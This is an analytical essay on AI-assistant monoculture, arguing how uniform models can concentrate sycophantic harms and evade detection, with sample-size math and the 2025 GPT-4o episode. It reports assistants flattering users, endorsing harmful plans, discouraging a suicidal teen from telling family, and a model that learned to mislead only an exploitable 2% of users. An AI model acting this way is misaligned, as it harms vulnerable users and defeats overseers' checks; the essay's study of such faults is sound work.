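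But an assistant that endorses the plan in 20% of conversations gives the man the same 67% chance over five new conversations, which he can have far sooner. He can also rephrase the request until it works and post the wording online for others to use with the same assistant, whereas a story that persuaded one doctor might not persuade the next.

### How a better algorithm can lower total quality

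Researchers have studied uniform decisions mostly in hiring and lending. They call it monoculture when the same system makes all decisions of one kind, and polyculture when many different systems make them. The terms come from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a crop that every farmer plants.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can lower the total quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than each of the systems it replaces. This can happen under ordinary conditions, without the more obvious danger of monoculture, a shock that the shared system handles badly.

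In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor. The two firms' recruiters make independent errors, but the vendor sells both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm, and rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. For the recruiters each wrong pair halves the probability of a ranking, and for the algorithm each wrong pair divides it by 2.2. The recruiters get the whole order right 38% of the time and the algorithm 41%. A firm's average hire is then worth:

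| | Competitor uses its own recruiters | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.282 | 2.239 |

A firm gets a better worker on average by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But if both firms use it, the average quality of their hires is 2.239, slightly less than the 2.241 they would get if both kept their own recruiters. The shared ranking hurts the firm that hires second, because that firm has to take the algorithm's second choice when an independent ranking might have put a better candidate first.

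Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on each ranking is better on average than the second-place candidate on the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left.

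The proof looks for the accuracy at which the algorithm is only just worth using. Write $U_A$ and $U_H$ for the average quality of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm or its own recruiters. Write $U_{AH}$ for the quality of the second firm's hire when the first used the algorithm and the second its own recruiters, and likewise for the other combinations. If the algorithm is no more accurate than the recruiters, the first condition means that a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm should keep its own recruiters. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm should switch. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good:

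$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH}$$

The left side is also the total quality when both firms use the algorithm. If both used their own recruiters, the total would be $U_H + U_{HH}$, which is higher because the second condition makes $U_{HH}$ larger than $U_{AH}$. If the algorithm were slightly more accurate, both firms would have a definite reason to use it, but the total would still be lower than with their own recruiters.

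When firms share one hiring algorithm, the losses in the published examples are small. In an example with two firms, hires were about 4% worse than with separate recruiters. In another with three firms, quality was 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under some models of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone gains.

The hiring theorem does not carry over directly to advice. The second firm loses because the first has already hired someone the second might have wanted, but one patient's good advice takes nothing away from the next patient. If each person asks one adviser and acts on the answer, a more accurate shared adviser improves the average outcome. The same problem could arise when the advice concerns something scarce, such as which flat to apply for or which specialist to see, because an assistant that sends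 everyone to the same clinic fills its waiting list.

### When the same people fail everywhere

Uniformity can also change who suffers the failures. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term systemic failure for a person whom every decision-maker fails, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. To measure whether this happens more often than chance would explain, they divide the observed rate by the rate that would result if each decision-maker's failures fell on people at random:

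$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ decision-makers fail the same person})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k}$$

Each *f* is one decision-maker's failure rate. If three advisers each fail 20% of people, the denominator is 0.8%. If all three fail the same 20%, *H* is 25.

To test whether shared training data makes models more likely to fail the same people, researchers trained models to make different predictions about each person, such as whether they have a job and whether they have health insurance. Some models learned from the same people's records, and others learned from separate samples of the same size. The error rates were almost identical, but in most comparisons the models with shared records were more likely to be wrong about the same person. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it.

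Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. For images, models built on a shared base model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. For text, the result depended on how developers had adapted the shared model, so two apps built on the same model could fail the same users or different ones.

For someone who uses an assistant every day, the failures that matter may be repeated ones from the same adviser. In a population where each person asks for personal advice ten times a year and 5% of the answers are harmful, failures that fall at random would give about 40% of people at least one harmful answer in a year and almost nobody more than three. If the failures depend on something stable about the person, such as how certain they sound or what the assistant has stored about them, 5% of people could get ten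 harmful answers while everyone else gets none. The average is half a harmful answer per person in both cases, but in the second case the affected 5% never hear the good advice that might have corrected the bad. The experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model misled only the exploitable 2% of its users, produced this kind of concentration.

### A defence of monoculture, and whether it covers advice

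In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, who also co-wrote the 2021 theorem with Jon Kleinberg, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger. On the worry about exclusion, they point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether the firms share an algorithm or each have their own. A candidate rejected by one firm under monoculture can still be hired by another, since the next firm chooses from the people who remain. Under polyculture, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second could still get nothing if each firm has a different favourite.

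They concede that the count changes if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. More people then find work under polyculture, but only because this version of the example has more jobs. They also agree that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people from film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They leave medicine to future work.

The defence based on a fixed number of places fails for advice, which resembles the case its proponents concede. Any number of people can receive a warning or a blessing today, and giving one to one person does not use up anyone else's. If 1,000 people with bad plans each consult three independent advisers who endorse such plans 20% of the time, about eight people hear no warning. If all three advisers are the same policy, which gives each person a fixed answer, 200 people hear none.

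Polyculture isn't necessarily better for these people. Unlike job applicants, who are harmed when every employer rejects them, people with bad plans are harmed by approval. Independent advisers would give at least one approval to 488 people out of 1,000, compared with 200 for the single policy. Whether variety helps depends on how many people consult several advisers and whether they are looking for a warning or for permission. If everyone asks only once, 200 people get approval either way.

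Their second defence concerns information, and here they accept more of the criticism. Several independent systems together hold more information than one system of the same quality, but a company could combine them and use the result everywhere. In their hiring simulations, firms could only estimate the true quality of 1,000 candidates. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates picked the best workers, followed closely by separate algorithms, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They acknowledge that building such a combination may cost too much in practice, because someone would have to collect all the information the separate systems hold.

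An AI assistant is partly a combination of this kind, since it learns from the writing of millions of people and the ratings of many users. It can know things that no single doctor does. But averaging removes only the errors that the sources do not share. If each source's error has a variance of $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the variance of the average of *N* sources is

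$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(N-1)r]}{N}$$

and it approaches $r\sigma^2$ as *N* grows. At a correlation of 0.2, a fifth of the variance remains no matter how many sources the company adds. Hedden and Raghavan gave the firms in their simulation independent errors, and they say elsewhere that real systems are unlikely to have them. Any tendency that all the sources share, such as a liking for agreeable answers, survives the averaging completely.

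They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good workers whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos that when firms are free to choose between shared and independent rankings, total quality cannot fall below half of the best possible. It's harder to see who would profit from correcting flattery. An employer eventually finds out whether a new worker is good and benefits from choosing well, but a company that tells a user an unwelcome truth may get a lower rating, and the user may never find out that the truth was useful.

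One serious objection to a monoculture is that it may stop learning. Suppose people choose one after another between two options of unknown quality, and each picks whichever has the better record so far. If everyone sees the same records and the better option has a run of bad luck at the start, nobody may try it again, and the whole population can get stuck with the worse one. If people are instead split into groups that see only their own records, the groups may settle on different options, and an observer who could see all the results would learn which is better.

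Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single population is more likely than separate groups to reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a group that starts from the same early evidence has a 10% chance of getting stuck on the worse option. A single population then has a 10% chance of never finding out that the other option is better, while the chance that three separate groups all get stuck is 0.1%.

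The proof requires that any person can choose any option regardless of what others choose. This is true of most advice but not of hiring, for which the paper adds a further simulation. Where the condition holds, the paper calls the theorem "a strong reason to favor polyculture". It also notes that large platforms deliberately try out options that look worse, and that users with different tastes or a willingness to take risks provide some variety without deliberate experimentation. An A/B test also provides variety in an assistant's answers while the test runs.

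For assistants under approval pressure, this argument for variety depends on what the records contain. Separate groups are more likely to discover which advice works if the records show patients' health six months later. If the records contain only thumbs-up ratings from the same afternoon, the groups are more likely to discover which advice pleases people. Three independent assistants that learn from such ratings could all learn that the man with the medicine prefers approval.

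## Does uniformity make a fault easier or harder to detect?

A company that knows which fault it is looking for can find it more easily in one model than in a thousand doctors. When nobody has thought of the fault, one model is harder to check, because there is no colleague whose different behavior would make people wonder why. Detection is hardest for outsiders, who cannot read other people's conversations.

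### One model is cheap to test

To measure how often an AI assistant endorses a plan to stop psychiatric medicine, a tester can send it the same request as many times as she likes. She needs about a dozen conversations with each of two versions to tell a 10% endorsement rate from a 60% rate. Telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800 with each, which a program can run overnight. To test 1,000 doctors the same way, researchers would have to send each of them an actor with an identical story. Hoppe and colleagues used real patients with back pain instead, and needed 943 of them to describe 23 doctors in one department.

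The tester can also change one thing at a time, such as how sure the user sounds, so that any consistent difference in the replies comes from that change. She can run the old weights beside the new ones, whereas a doctor cannot go back to answering as he would have in 2019. After a repair, she can rerun the same prompts to check whether it worked.

Hedden and Raghavan see a similar advantage in hiring. They write that monoculture might make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate because who gets a job depends directly on one algorithm's ranking. With many algorithms, it depends on all the rankings together and on the order in which firms hire, so an investigator has to separate their effects before she can find the source of a bias.

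Uniformity starts to make a fault easier to detect only once someone suspects a problem. An investigator in a hiring case can compare the people who applied with the people who got jobs, but nobody keeps comparable lists of who received advice and what happened to them. If a man stops taking his medicine with an assistant's encouragement and ends up in hospital, his medical record may not mention the assistant.

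### How large a sample a rare harm needs

Serious harm from conversations is probably rare, and rare events need large samples. To compare a harm's rate $p_1$ under one version with its rate $p_2$ under another, the number of users needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

With *z* values of 1.96 and 0.84, the comparison gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the rates are equal and detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time.

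OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07%. Suppose an update raised that to 0.10%. Then

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0017}{0.0003^2} \approx 148{,}000$$

With 1.2 billion weekly users, the increase would affect 360,000 people a week. The company could detect it by comparing two groups, each with about 0.012% of its users. With 1% of users in each group, it could distinguish a rate of 0.070% from one of 0.073%.

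A clinician with 2,000 patients would expect 1.4 cases at the lower rate and 2.0 at the higher one. She would see no cases about 25% of the time at the lower rate and 14% of the time at the higher, so her own cases would hardly help her distinguish the two rates. Researchers would need 74 such clinicians in each group to detect the difference if patients' outcomes were independent. If outcomes among patients of the same clinician had a correlation of 0.001, they would need about 222.

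These calculations assume that the company can recognise cases accurately. OpenAI warns that its detection system will produce some false alarms if it is to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose the system finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. At a true rate of 0.07%, it flags 0.163% of users, and six in ten of those are false alarms. At a true rate of 0.10%, it flags 0.190%. A real increase of 43% would then appear as a 17% increase, and each group would need about 380,000 users to detect it. That is still easy for a large provider, but a small change in how the system flags people could look like a change in how many are ill.

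### Where the comparison comes from

A large sample makes a measured rate more precise, but the company still needs another rate to compare it with. In medicine, practice variation provides one. Barnett and colleagues could estimate the harm of opioid prescriptions because doctors in the same emergency department differed so much in how often they prescribed them. Write $D_H$ and $D_L$ for the share of patients who received an opioid from high and low prescribers, and $Y_H$ and $Y_L$ for the share who later became long-term users. A simple estimate of the harm per extra prescription is

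$$\frac{Y_H - Y_L}{D_H - D_L}$$

The two prescribing rates were 24.1% and 7.3%, a gap of 16.8 points. If long-term use was, say, 1.3% in the high-prescribing group and 1.0% in the other, dividing the 0.3-point difference by 16.8 gives about one additional long-term user for every 56 extra prescriptions. This estimate holds only if high prescribers did not differ in some other way that led to long-term use.

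If every doctor had prescribed at the same rate, the denominator would be zero and this method could not produce an estimate. Researchers could still have compared patients who received opioids with patients who did not, but the first group would have been in more pain to begin with and might have needed more painkillers later whatever the doctor did.

Once a company has released an update to everyone, all its users face the same policy, and having a billion users rather than a thousand doesn't help it work out what would have happened under a different one. The company can compare this month with last month, but other things change too. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 and 800 million by October, and the new users may have differed from the existing ones.

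Even a single model can approve a request from some people and not from others who send the same one, because its answers are randomly sampled. If the company learned what happened to both groups afterwards, it could compare them and measure any harm from the approval. This would not work for a habit that appears in every conversation, because there would be no group without it to compare.

A month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the same problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily and found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the researchers could compare heavy users with light ones but could not tell how any of them would have fared without it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people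 may have used it more.

### Ratings that rise with the fault

Companies notice many faults because ratings fall, but sycophancy may raise ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own life with an assistant for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person a model that either affirmed what the person had done or did not. People with the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

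The study measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they later apologised. But a company that ran the same comparison as an A/B test and looked only at ratings and return visits would have released the affirming model. The April 2025 update passed OpenAI's tests in much the same way.

Patients rate doctors a little higher when they get an unnecessary antibiotic. But pharmacies record prescriptions, hospitals record admissions, and insurers have records of both, so a researcher can find a doctor who has excellent ratings but whose patients do badly. An AI assistant's logs contain the conversation and perhaps a thumbs-up, but usually not what happened as a result.

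### Conversations that only the company can read

Each user sees only their own conversations. A woman whose assistant praises her plan to cut off her sister cannot know that it praised 10,000 similar plans the same week. Patients are in much the same position, but doctors talk to one another, take over each other's patients and read each other's notes. Users of an assistant have to share their conversations deliberately, by posting screenshots, as they did in April 2025 because the flattery was funny. People are less likely to post a conversation about their marriage or their medicine, and someone who thinks the advice was good has no reason to post it as a warning.

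OpenAI could see the pattern in its logs if it looked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. By OpenAI's account, the safety evaluations that could block a release also concentrated on harm done by malicious users. Neither check would find a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

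Outsiders cannot search the logs, and they often lack a reliable copy of the model to test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the company's safety report. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only five documented a way to request a fixed version. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. Six of the nine companies had terms of service that either restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside testing.

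One rater did the scoring, though a second researcher checked the evidence, and the study counts only what companies make public. A company with poor public records may keep good ones internally, but outside testers can see only the public ones. GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed between two rounds of tests in 2025. An undisclosed change to the model would explain the reversal, but Kirgis and colleagues could not confirm one.

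### The March 2025 version of GPT-4o

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after the April rollback is a useful test of whether uniformity makes faults easier to detect, because it served hundreds of millions of people for months and its faults were far less obvious than those of the withdrawn update. OpenAI had released this version, which staff called GG, in late March, a month before that update.

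Sam Altman and other leaders had already received a stream of emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Shortly after the April update went out, he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those updates included GG. But GG was better than its predecessor at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. GG remained the default until 7 August.

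OpenAI had noticed the manner of GG's replies by the end of April, but it had not measured how they affected people. The withdrawn update probably also made GG look better than it was. On 2 May, OpenAI described GG, the restored version, as having "more balanced responses". That was true compared with the version it had just removed, but a comparison with the version before GG might have been less favorable.

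Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The deaths they describe include that of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

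The transcripts in such cases are good evidence of what the model wrote, some of it dangerous, but much weaker evidence that the model caused the crises. Suppose one person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, with or without a chatbot. Among 500 million users, about 28,000 would have one in the 101 days between the rollback and the release of GPT-5, and many of them would have talked to ChatGPT while unwell. Fifty cases are too few to show an increase over that number. They also can't rule out an increase of thousands, because they are only the cases that reporters could find. The count also doesn't separate GG from other versions, and Raine's conversations about suicide may have begun before GG arrived.

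In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the three groups contained about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

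These numbers show how many troubled people use the product. They cannot show whether the product caused the trouble, because the company gave no matching rate for people who do not use it. They also describe the period after GPT-5 had replaced GG. To find out whether GG made matters worse, OpenAI would need to run the same detection system, with the same settings, on conversations from before late March, from the months when GG was the default, and from after August. Growth in the audience could still distort the comparison. A better test would have been to keep a random group of users on the older version while GG was the default.

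### Substitutes for colleagues

An A/B test is the closest substitute for practice variation. It has the advantage that a computer assigns users at random, so the groups differ only by chance, whereas high and low prescribers might differ in many ways. But companies usually end the test when they release the new version. Harm that takes months to appear, such as a growing reliance on the assistant for companionship, will not show up in a trial that lasts days or weeks.

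A company could fix this by leaving one user in 1,000 on the old version for six months after a release. That would be 1.2 million people, far more than the 148,000 needed in the example. Those users would wait longer for any improvement and stay exposed to any fault that the new version had removed. The company would also have to measure something other than approval, such as signs of distress in the logs or answers to a survey some months later.

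People who choose an older model are a poor substitute for a randomly chosen group. Subscribers who kept using GPT-4o after GPT-5 arrived did so largely because they liked its warmth, and people attached to a model may differ from other users in the very way a researcher wants to study.

Earlier versions can also serve as a baseline in tests with fixed prompts, which need no users, but the result depends on which version is chosen. OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which the company already knew had been too agreeable. On a separate automated test of difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to draw out bad replies. If its staff picked ones on which the older model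 had failed, that model was bound to score badly.

Human judgement gives a baseline that does not change when the company updates its model. Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with people on the same kinds of question. On general requests for advice, the models explicitly endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than people did. The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided they were. The models cleared the poster in 51% of these cases.

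Unlike doctors, Reddit readers are under little pressure to please the person they are judging, who does not pay them or rate them for their jobs. But other readers' votes affect which replies people see, and the researchers note that the human answers probably reflect American norms. The forum's verdict also leaves out the readers who disagreed, so the 51% figure overstates the error on close cases.

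A panel of doctors would be a better baseline for the man and his medicine, and it should preserve their disagreements. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A model that disagrees with one clinician a quarter of the time may therefore differ no more than a second clinician would. If 10% of doctors would approve the man's plan and a model approves it in 60% of conversations, the model is well outside the profession's normal range, and we can see that without settling which doctor is right.

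### What outside tests measure

Researchers who lack the logs mostly test sycophancy by writing prompts and counting replies. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, built a test that needs no correct answers. They add a sentence to a question that nudges the model towards "yes", such as "It is certainly the case", and then the opposite sentence. The score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudged towards yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudged towards no})}$$

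with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. A model that answers yes 60% of the time after the first nudge and 30% after the second scores 0.30. A score of 0 means that the nudge made no difference, and a negative score that the model tended to go against it.

The test covered six models, with 500 questions from each of three sources: Reddit quarrels, pairs of answers to compare, and debate topics. Nearly all followed the nudge. On the quarrels, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, a ratio of about 3.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, a ratio of about 1.35. The effect generally grew with the user's certainty and was strongest when the nudge was a command, such as "Consider that it's certainly A". Telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes made it follow the nudge more and sometimes made it contradict the user, so a developer could use the test to check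 whether a fix had overcorrected.

SWAY isolates the effect of the user's opinion very well because the nudge adds no evidence, but it misses approval that doesn't depend on that opinion. An assistant that endorsed the man's plan 60% of the time, whether he sounded sure or doubtful, would score 0, even though it would be six times as likely as before to endorse the plan. The models also had to answer with a single word or letter, whereas a sycophantic reply often contains correct advice alongside the flattery. They were tested without ChatGPT's memory or a long conversation. Bhalla and Gligorić add that they tested only English, did not ask users what felt sycophantic, and cannot stop developers from training models to score well on a public test.

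Anyone can run a rough test of whether a model agrees with whatever it is told by making opposite claims in separate conversations. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and got the reply "I agree with part of that". In a new conversation she said it had made them lonelier, and the reply began "Broadly, yes." With only one reply to each claim, the difference could be due to chance, and the second claim may also be closer to the evidence. A tester needs many replies to the same pair of claims to tell whether the difference is due to chance.

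*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ways researchers had tested for sycophancy. They gave the model a user with a stated identity, asked "Are you sure?", planted misleading words or images, or had another model grade the replies. None of the tests measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. That gap matters if the aim is to remove irritating flattery, but it matters less for preventing harm, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought more highly of the assistant that affirmed them, and users will not report a fault they cannot see.

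Multi-turn tests are closer to the conversations that worry clinicians, but they are laborious. Kirgis and colleagues ran 28 conversations by hand in ChatGPT. GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning, while GPT-5 did so increasingly as the user got worse. Counting referrals alone would have missed this difference.

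Such tests show how a model behaves when a user is in trouble, but not how often that happens. At a rate of 0.07%, only about one in 50 samples of 28 ordinary users would include someone with possible signs of psychosis or mania, so researchers have to write the difficult conversations themselves. Only the company knows how common such conversations are. Testing a model's replies also doesn't show what happened to the person. According to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a randomised trial of a chatbot that guides people's reflection, no earlier field study had measured both whether such a chatbot was sycophantic and whether that harmed the people it was meant to help.

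### Sudden, gradual and targeted faults

A fault can appear all at once, build up over many updates, or affect only some users, and the pattern largely determines which checks will find it.

| Check | Sudden fault | Gradual fault | Targeted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' complaints | Good if the fault is crude | Poor | Poor |
| A/B test against the previous version | Good if staff measure more than approval | Poor, since each step is small | Poor unless staff compare kinds of user |
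| Fixed prompts run on a much older version | Good | Good | Good only if the prompts include the affected users |
| Comparison with human judgement | Good | Good | Good only if the cases include the affected users |
| Search of the company's logs | Good, but only after release | Good if the definition of harm stays the same | Good if staff know which users to compare |

A sudden fault is the easiest to find because it is large. The April 2025 update changed ChatGPT's manner so much that users noticed within a day. A dozen well-chosen prompts would probably have revealed the change before release, but OpenAI's checks included none.

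Small changes can pass every check if the company compares each version only with the one before. Suppose each update raises the share of blessings by one point, starting at 10%, and the company runs 2,000 test conversations on each version. The first comparison has only about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference. After ten updates the share is 20%, and 200 conversations with the newest version and 200 with the original would be enough to show the difference. The company therefore needs to keep an old version that it has good reason to trust and test new versions against it.

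Behaviour can also drift while one person keeps using the same assistant. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) followed GPT-4.1's conversations with users over four weeks and found that it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. It set limits and referred people elsewhere more often, but rarely challenged what they said. A test that counted every limit and referral as healthy resistance would have recorded an improvement, and a single-question test would have missed the change because each reply looks reasonable on its own.

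The warning signs in a user's messages can be just as spread out. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry serious concerns from one conversation to the next, since a request can look harmless without last week's messages. OpenAI reports that the notes raised safe responses by 39% in its tests on suicide and self-harm with GPT-5.5 Instant. Anyone reviewing logs for faults in the model needs the same context, because the model's approval of the man's plan looks much worse if he had written about hearing voices a month earlier.

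A targeted fault is the hardest to find because it barely changes the average. Suppose 5% of users get a harmful reply, and an update raises that rate to 50% for the 2% of users who respond well to encouragement, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%. Detecting that increase takes about 10,000 users with the update and 10,000 without it. If the company already knew which users to check, it would need only a dozen in each group.

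A provider usually does not know which kinds of user a fault affects, so it has to try many ways of dividing them. A team that compared 1,000 kinds of user at the usual 5% threshold would get about 50 false alarms. A threshold strict enough to remove nearly all of these would still require only about 35 users of each kind per version, so a large provider could easily run the search. The harder task is deciding which kinds of user to compare. Age, country and length of use are obvious candidates. But in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to single out users by whether they liked red or blue, which a safety team is unlikely to think of checking.

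A doctor who misleads only her most trusting patients is also hard to catch, because most of her patients would speak well of her. But when she goes on holiday, another doctor sees those patients and reads her notes. An assistant's conversations get no such check unless the company arranges one, for instance by having a different model or a clinician review a random sample of conversations from each kind of user.

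## Would several competing models restore the variety of a profession?

When a doctor goes on holiday, a colleague sees her patients and may notice what she has missed. A rival company's model could likewise reveal an AI assistant's mistakes, as long as enough of the assistant's users consult it and it does not make the same ones.

### How people divide their use

ChatGPT's share of browser visits to the leading assistants' websites fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), which draws on estimates by the analytics company Similarweb. ChatGPT did not lose visits over 2026, but Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude grew faster. The decline in share may have stopped, since Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) put it at about 53% in May.

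Counting phone apps changes the estimate of ChatGPT's share. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Graphite, using Similarweb data on both websites and apps, put ChatGPT at 81.4% of AI assistant traffic for July to September.

| Assistant | Browser visits, September 2026 | Browser and app use, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
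| Gemini | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% |
| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot | 1.5% | not included |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Neither column covers AI built into other products, such as Copilot in Microsoft Office, or models used through an API. Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* adds that a visit can be a question that takes a few seconds or a long working session.

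This concentration would leave users with few separate advisers even if the companies' models failed independently. Suppose each company's model is equally likely to have a fault, and a fault reaches everyone who uses that model. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and so on are the companies' shares of use, the effective number is

$$M = \frac{1}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots}$$

Three companies with a third of the users each would count as three. The count is about 2.6 using the browser shares in the table, and about 1.5 using the shares that include apps. A thousand doctors whose failures have a correlation of 0.02 still count as about 48 independent doctors.

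Small rivals add less variety than their number suggests. The OECD paper *How people are using GenAI chatbots* found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received essentially all web traffic to chatbots in the 37 countries it covered. People who used another chatbot almost always used one of the three as well. A small rival can therefore give them a second opinion, but few people rely on it alone.

The same analysis suggests that one company's customers make a poor comparison group for another's. Claude's users were more likely to visit LinkedIn and GitHub, a site for programmers, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's were more likely to visit YouTube and Instagram. If ChatGPT's users were lonelier than Claude's, the cause could be the model or the kind of person who chooses it.

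### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the one with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

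More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points, so a user who switches from one leading assistant to another company's may gain little independence. On the second leaderboard, which covers openly available models, company and architecture each mattered more than accuracy.

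These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often a second model would catch the first one's mistake. If the second model is right on 70% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and repeats the first model's error on 60% of the rest, it confirms the mistake 18% of the time. Agreement above chance is also to be expected, even among people. Writers of multiple-choice tests pick wrong answers that look tempting, so two students who miss the same question will often choose the same one.

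Agreement between models can be a sign that they are right, even when a test marks them wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found that every pair gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, but in six of those the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley regards these cases as exceptional.

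Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, and the models may have been correct to rank them low. But if one firm's model misjudges an applicant, the next firm's model may make the same mistake.

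*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports much stronger correlation in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question was its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77, and it was almost the same without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

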